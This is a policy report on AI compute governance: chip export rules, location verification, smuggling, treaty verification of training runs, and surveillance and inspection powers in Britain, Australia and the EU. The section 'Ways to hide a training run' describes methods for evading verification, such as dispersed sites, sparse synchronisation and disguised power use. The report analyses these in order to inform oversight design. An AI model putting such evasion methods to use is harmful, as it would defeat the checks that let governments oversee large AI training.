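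Officials could use these records to see who is renting a large cluster, but they might still miss a well-disguised front company. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from earlier advice on remote computing from BIS, Commerce's export control office, and that Congress still hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. But Commerce has a better argument here than it had over Fable 5, because someone does export the chips and export law often restricts how buyers use what they receive. Its argument is weaker for chips already installed abroad, because the rule treats a new use of those chips as a "transfer" even if nobody moves them.

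### Where the chips are

Buyers can also move chips after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check for this, but it was not yet law by 4 December 2026. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House in June, would give Commerce a year to require reliable checks on whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. Exporters might use inspections, statements from trusted companies or signals from the chips. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or new hardware. It also leaves out chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't help officials find training runs there. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects Commerce's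 Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of only ten more staff, which suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

One inexpensive way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai and return. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested.

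*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system can't track chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they have to be running and connected to respond. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location technologies can be brittle, nobody has tested them at scale, and users can easily fake some kinds of location report. These limits are good reasons to combine signals with inspections.

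In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

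On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. This is strong evidence that tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show how well the software would work against a determined smuggler. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how auditors will verify locations.

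### Beijing's suspicion of Nvidia

Chinese officials objected to trackable chips well before this. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain the risk of back doors in it. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

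Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. But the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported.

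The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. But the regulator's worry about future chips was reasonable. Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. Washington could then disable a chip abroad by refusing to renew its licence. The Chip Security Act would require far less, but Chinese buyers have to consider what Congress might require later.

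### What Chinese officials can see at home

Large data centres in China need approval from planning officials, who review their energy use before construction. Since 2022 the government has steered many new centres towards eight regional hubs, several in western provinces with cheap power. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the government was planning a national network to sell spare computing power, because many data centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. The officials running such a network could learn who rented chips, how many and for how long, but the network might not include a private developer's own cluster.

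Foreigners can use some of the same paperwork. In July 2025 Bloomberg examined approvals and tender documents for about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Their builders planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American law barred them from buying, but may have received far fewer.

### The chips that both governments miss

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range suggests that outsiders know little about the scale of smuggling. The center's median estimate was 140,000 chips, almost enough for the example run.

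In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips directly from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia calls the known diversion of American products "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. That might be true of the cases investigators have found, but nobody knows how many they have missed.

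Beijing's own count is probably incomplete too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had rarely stopped restricted chips if the importer paid the duty. They have since checked shipments more strictly, but smugglers still have good reason to mislabel them.

### Checking a limit on training

If countries ever agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking for large training runs. It says that a direct ban on dangerous AI would be ideal, but that people don't yet understand the dangers well enough to write one. Inspectors would first rule out computers too small to matter, such as home PCs, and then verify that the rest weren't doing a prohibited run.

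In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one way to do the second step. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would read the records of randomly chosen chips, and the developer would have to show how its training had produced those weights. The inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's account.

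Random checks can work well because a large run uses so many chips. Suppose a country has registered three million chips and secretly uses 145,000 of them, or just under 5 per cent, for a banned run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has about a 95 per cent chance of missing the run. If she picks 60, that chance falls to 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. But this works only if the chips' records are reliable and the country has registered all its chips. Checking registered chips would not reveal a run on 145,000 smuggled chips in an undeclared building.

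*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, proposes stricter controls. Monitors would watch each data centre's power use, heat and network traffic, which can provide "some clues" about what the chips are doing, according to the notes. They might also limit the speed of connections between chips, so developers could run models but would struggle to train large ones. If monitors could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

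Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still needed research, and governments would need safeguards against abuse. Inspectors would also have to check a run without learning the developer's secrets, so that a rival could not use the inspections to spy.

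### Ways to hide a training run

A developer could split the example run among ten sites, each with about 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts of power. These sites would be much harder to spot in satellite images than a single large one. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, so splitting a run between sites is feasible.

The difficulty is moving data between the sites. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. If the sites exchanged that much after every training step, and a step took ten seconds, each would need a connection of about 1,600 gigabits a second. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that groups of chips could train separately and combine their results only once every 500 steps. That would cut the requirement to about 3 gigabits a second, which is easy to rent. They tested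 the method on small models, and it may work less well for the largest ones. If it works, it will also weaken treaty limits on connection speeds. But the developer would still need 145,000 chips, so chip sales and customs records could reveal a run that did not show up in satellite pictures.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they reduce the number of chips needed as well. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the example model two years later with about 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts. A government could lower its threshold as algorithms improved, but would then have to monitor many more companies, including some with no interest in frontier AI. Monitoring would still reveal the largest runs, which will probably produce the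 most capable models because the leading developers can use the better algorithms too.

A developer could also claim that its chips were running models for customers. Power use might show otherwise, because training often makes it rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips compute and pause together, while customer demand tends to follow the time of day. But engineers already smooth out those swings to protect the grid, sometimes by giving waiting chips pointless work, which would also disguise the run. Much recent training also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers looks a lot like serving customers when observed from outside the building.

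Some dangerous uses need no training. A developer could use the 145,000 chips to run many copies of a finished model to look for software flaws or do AI research. It could also let the model work longer on each problem, which often gives better results. A limit on training runs would not cover these uses, and a location check would show only that the chips were where they should be.

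## Britain, Australia and the European Union

Few of the largest training runs take place in Britain, Australia or the European Union, but their governments have legal powers over AI companies that serve their residents. Britain and Australia can make technology companies help the police and intelligence services, and the European Union has given a regulator the right to inspect models.

| Place | Power | Who uses it | Who must approve |
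|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Make a company able to help with surveillance | Police and intelligence services | A minister and a judge |
| Britain | Hack a computer | Police and intelligence services | A minister or police chief, and a judge |
| Britain | Block the sale of a company | Ministers | No judge, but the company can go to court afterwards |
| Australia | Make a company help with surveillance | Police and intelligence services | An agency head or two ministers |
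| European Union | Inspect a general-purpose AI model and restrict it | The European Commission, as regulator | No judge, but the EU's courts can review its decisions |
| EU member states | Intercept messages and hack computers | National police and intelligence services | Depends on the country |

### Britain's notices and warrants

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications company a *technical capability notice*. The company must then maintain the means to help with surveillance, which can include removing encryption it applied itself. Officials still need a separate warrant to read anyone's messages.

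The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider how many users the notice would affect, whether it is technically feasible and what it would cost. If she decides the notice is necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The company can ask for a review, but under a 2024 amendment it may not reduce officials' existing access during the review. It also needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

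British law calls hacking *equipment interference*. A warrant for it lets officials enter a computer or network and take communications or "any other information", a phrase broad enough to cover model weights. A minister approves warrants for the intelligence services, a chief constable usually approves them for the police, and a judicial commissioner then reviews the decision. British intelligence officers generally need a warrant even to hack a foreign computer from Britain. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, would therefore need a judicial commissioner's approval to hack a laboratory in Hangzhou from its headquarters in Cheltenham, while the NSA could hack the same laboratory without a judge's approval. But the commissioner hears only the government's side, so the laboratory could not object.

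Britain can also stop foreigners from buying its technology. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs approval to acquire more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can block a deal, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensor technology to a Beijing company, and ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a factory in Wales. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, in 2014, before the act was passed.

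### The demand for Apple's backups

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts users' online backups so that even Apple can't read them. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice requiring access to this data. The Washington Post revealed the demand on 7 February, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The notice applied to users anywhere in the world, according to a later court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

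Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month but kept it available elsewhere. The company said it had never built a back door and never would. The government still got part of what it wanted, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary backups and can open them when it receives a valid warrant.

Apple then challenged the notice before the tribunal. The Home Office wanted to keep even the hearing date out of the public court list. The judges called this "a truly extraordinary step" and confirmed in April 2025 that Apple had brought the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy*.

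The American government objected because the notice covered Americans' data. A British official told the Financial Times in July that the dispute had annoyed the US vice-president and that the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users. American officials had stopped pressing Britain to withdraw it. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that month because circumstances had changed.

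The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), say that Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, gives July as the date of the second notice, perhaps because the notice was confused with the claim.

Throughout this time the Home Office refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who oversees Britain's freedom of information law, upheld such a refusal in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

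On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice, and found that the government had not shown that admitting this would harm national security. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They postponed deciding how much of the notice's content the public could see.

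The ruling did not cancel the notice, and TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the feature remains unavailable in Britain. The judges expect to hear the main case in the first half of 2027. They will also hear a claim by the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International that the whole system of notices is unlawful (Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*).

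The law required a judicial commissioner to approve the first notice, so a commissioner presumably accepted that a demand covering users worldwide was proportionate. The commissioner's reasons are secret. American pressure, rather than the British safeguards, seems to have narrowed the notice, and the change helped only people outside Britain.

### A notice to an AI developer

Liberty (2026) describes these notices as orders to change a service so that Britain can use its investigatory powers. Britain could probably use the Investigatory Powers Act to issue one to an AI service. The Act covers companies that offer telecommunications services to people in Britain, even from abroad, and defines those services to include storing or managing communications. It also says a communication can be "between a person and a thing", which fits a conversation with a chatbot.

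Most chatbot companies can already read their users' prompts, so they would have no encryption to remove. A notice might instead require a developer to build a tool that copies a suspect's chats as the suspect types. A notice could matter more to a company that runs its model inside sealed hardware to keep its own staff from reading prompts. Apple has used this kind of design for some of its AI features since 2024. The Home Secretary could order such a company to keep a way to read the prompts, and the company would then face the choice Apple faced over its backups.

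A technical capability notice would be a poor way to obtain a model or change its behaviour, because the company's duty is to help officials carry out warrants and similar authorisations. The Home Secretary couldn't easily use one to make a developer train a model for GCHQ or remove a model's safeguards against hacking. A *national security notice*, another power in the act, might work better. It can require a telecommunications operator in Britain to provide services that help an intelligence service work more effectively, which on a broad reading could include giving GCHQ priority access to a model. Both kinds of notice need a judicial commissioner's approval, and Britain isn't publicly known to have used either on an AI developer.

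### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets police and intelligence services seek help from companies in three ways. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice requires a company to do something it can already do, such as copy data it holds. A technical capability notice requires it to build something new. The head of an agency can issue an assistance notice, while a capability notice needs the approval of the Attorney-General and the communications minister. Neither notice needs a judge's approval, but officials still need a warrant to read messages if the law would normally require one.

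The act covers companies anywhere that provide an electronic service to users in Australia, so it can apply to an American chatbot company. A company that disobeys a notice can be fined roughly A$10 million or more, and anyone who reveals a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

Officials can't use any of these measures to make a company create a *systemic weakness* or leave one unfixed. The act defines this as a weakness that "affects a whole class of technology". The government may ask for a weakness that affects only a particular person's device or account, but not if it would endanger other people's data. A capability notice also can't require a company to build a new way to remove encryption. On its face, this would rule out the demand Britain made to Apple.

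These limits would protect some AI companies less than they protect a phone maker. Apple would struggle to weaken one phone without creating a tool that works on others. A chatbot company processes everyone's messages on its own servers, so it could copy one customer's chats, or secretly send that customer's questions to an altered model, without affecting other accounts. Officials could argue that this change is selective. The company might reply that the tool would endanger every customer if an intruder took control of it. It is unclear from the definition who would win.

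A company can ask for a technical expert and a former judge to independently assess a proposed capability notice, but their report doesn't bind the Attorney-General. James Renwick, then the official monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended in 2020 that an independent tribunal should approve compulsory notices. Agencies had not issued any capability notices by then, partly because companies cooperated when asked.

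### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission, the EU's executive body, stronger rights to examine frontier models than any American agency has. These rights cover *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers have had duties under the act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

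The act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American order of 2023. Developers must test these models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its normal remote connection or by other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

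A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. A developer might pay that to keep a valuable secret, but the threat of losing European customers may be more persuasive.

The Commission can use these regulatory powers to check whether a model is dangerous, but not to take the model for spying, and it must protect the developer's trade secrets. The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not use it to inspect a French intelligence agency's system if the agency used it only to find flaws in foreign networks. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

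The act's reach also depends on whether a developer offers its model in Europe. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, so the Commission would have had a weak claim to inspect it, even though the model's hacking abilities could affect European networks. An American developer could avoid much of the act by withholding its most dangerous models from Europeans.

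### The courts' limits on surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg restricts intelligence agencies, which the AI Act does not cover. The court is not part of the European Union, and its rulings bind 46 countries, including Britain. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged GCHQ's bulk interception of messages from undersea cables, a practice Edward Snowden had revealed. The court held that a country may intercept communications in bulk, but needs safeguards at every stage, from choosing which cables to tap to searching what it has collected.

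Britain's old system failed this test for three reasons. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior approval within the agency. The 2016 act had introduced judicial commissioners by the time the court ruled. The judgment therefore allowed mass collection to continue under closer supervision.

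The Strasbourg court was much less tolerant of weakened encryption. Russia had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help it decrypt messages. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court found that this violated the right to privacy, because a way into some users' encrypted messages would weaken protection for everyone. Apple can make the same argument against its notice. The government could reply that Britain requires a judge's approval and a warrant for each target, safeguards that Russia lacked. Those safeguards address abuse by officials but not the court's concern that criminals could exploit the same weakness.

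Foreigners can also rely on these rulings. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the court held that people living abroad could complain about British agencies intercepting their messages in Britain. The engineer in Hangzhou therefore has a right to privacy against GCHQ that the Fourth Amendment doesn't give him against the NSA. He would still have trouble enforcing it, because GCHQ would not tell him it had read his email.

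The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has set stricter limits on making companies collect data for the state. In 2020 it held in *La Quadrature du Net* that governments may not normally require telecommunications companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records. They may do so temporarily if they face a serious threat to national security, subject to review by a court or independent body. EU law doesn't cover a spy agency that taps a cable without making a company help, so the Strasbourg court's rules matter more in those cases.

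In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down an agreement that had let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy there against American surveillance. A lower EU court upheld the replacement agreement in September 2025. If the Court of Justice rejected that one too, American AI developers could lose an easy way to process European customers' data in the United States.

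### Allies without access

None of these laws gives Britain, Australia or the European Union a secure supply of frontier models. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can cut off their foreign customers. All three can make a company change its service or leave their markets, but they can't easily make it supply a product that American law forbids it to export.

The US licence order of June 2026 made no exception for allies. As worded, it required staff at Britain's AI Security Institute to get a licence to use Fable 5, whose safeguards the institute had helped test days earlier. It also covered Australian banks and European ministries. The Commerce Department's first exemption favoured American organisations, so allied ones had to wait until the department lifted the order.

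The British government asked for an exemption. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that another country had cut off everyone in Britain from the world's most advanced AI (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). Washington said there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The European Commission called security a shared problem and said the measures should not discriminate against partners, as relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

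The shutdown did little immediate harm because it was short and other models still worked. But it showed allied governments that they had no reliable way to prevent or shorten the next one.

In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute before release, the first time it had excluded the institute from such tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute until American officials had tested them, and an American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so the policy was either new or inconsistently applied.

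The White House reversed its position in October after Narayan lobbied for access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain still had no legal right to the models, and its institute can test them only if developers agree. The institute's technical skill gives developers a reason to cooperate, but American officials had interrupted that cooperation with a request.

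Britain and the EU want to depend less on American companies. Britain has a £500 million fund for its own AI developers. The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes the Act as an attempt to keep foreign states from controlling Europe's access to important AI. Both efforts began before the licence order, but the order gave their supporters a much stronger argument.

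Money alone won't remove the dependence quickly. Mistral, the leading French developer, is not American-owned, but it trains its models on Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. If Commerce sent Google a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, British researchers might need an American licence to work on a model they had helped build. Openly published models would avoid that risk, but they are usually less capable, and many of the best ones come from China.
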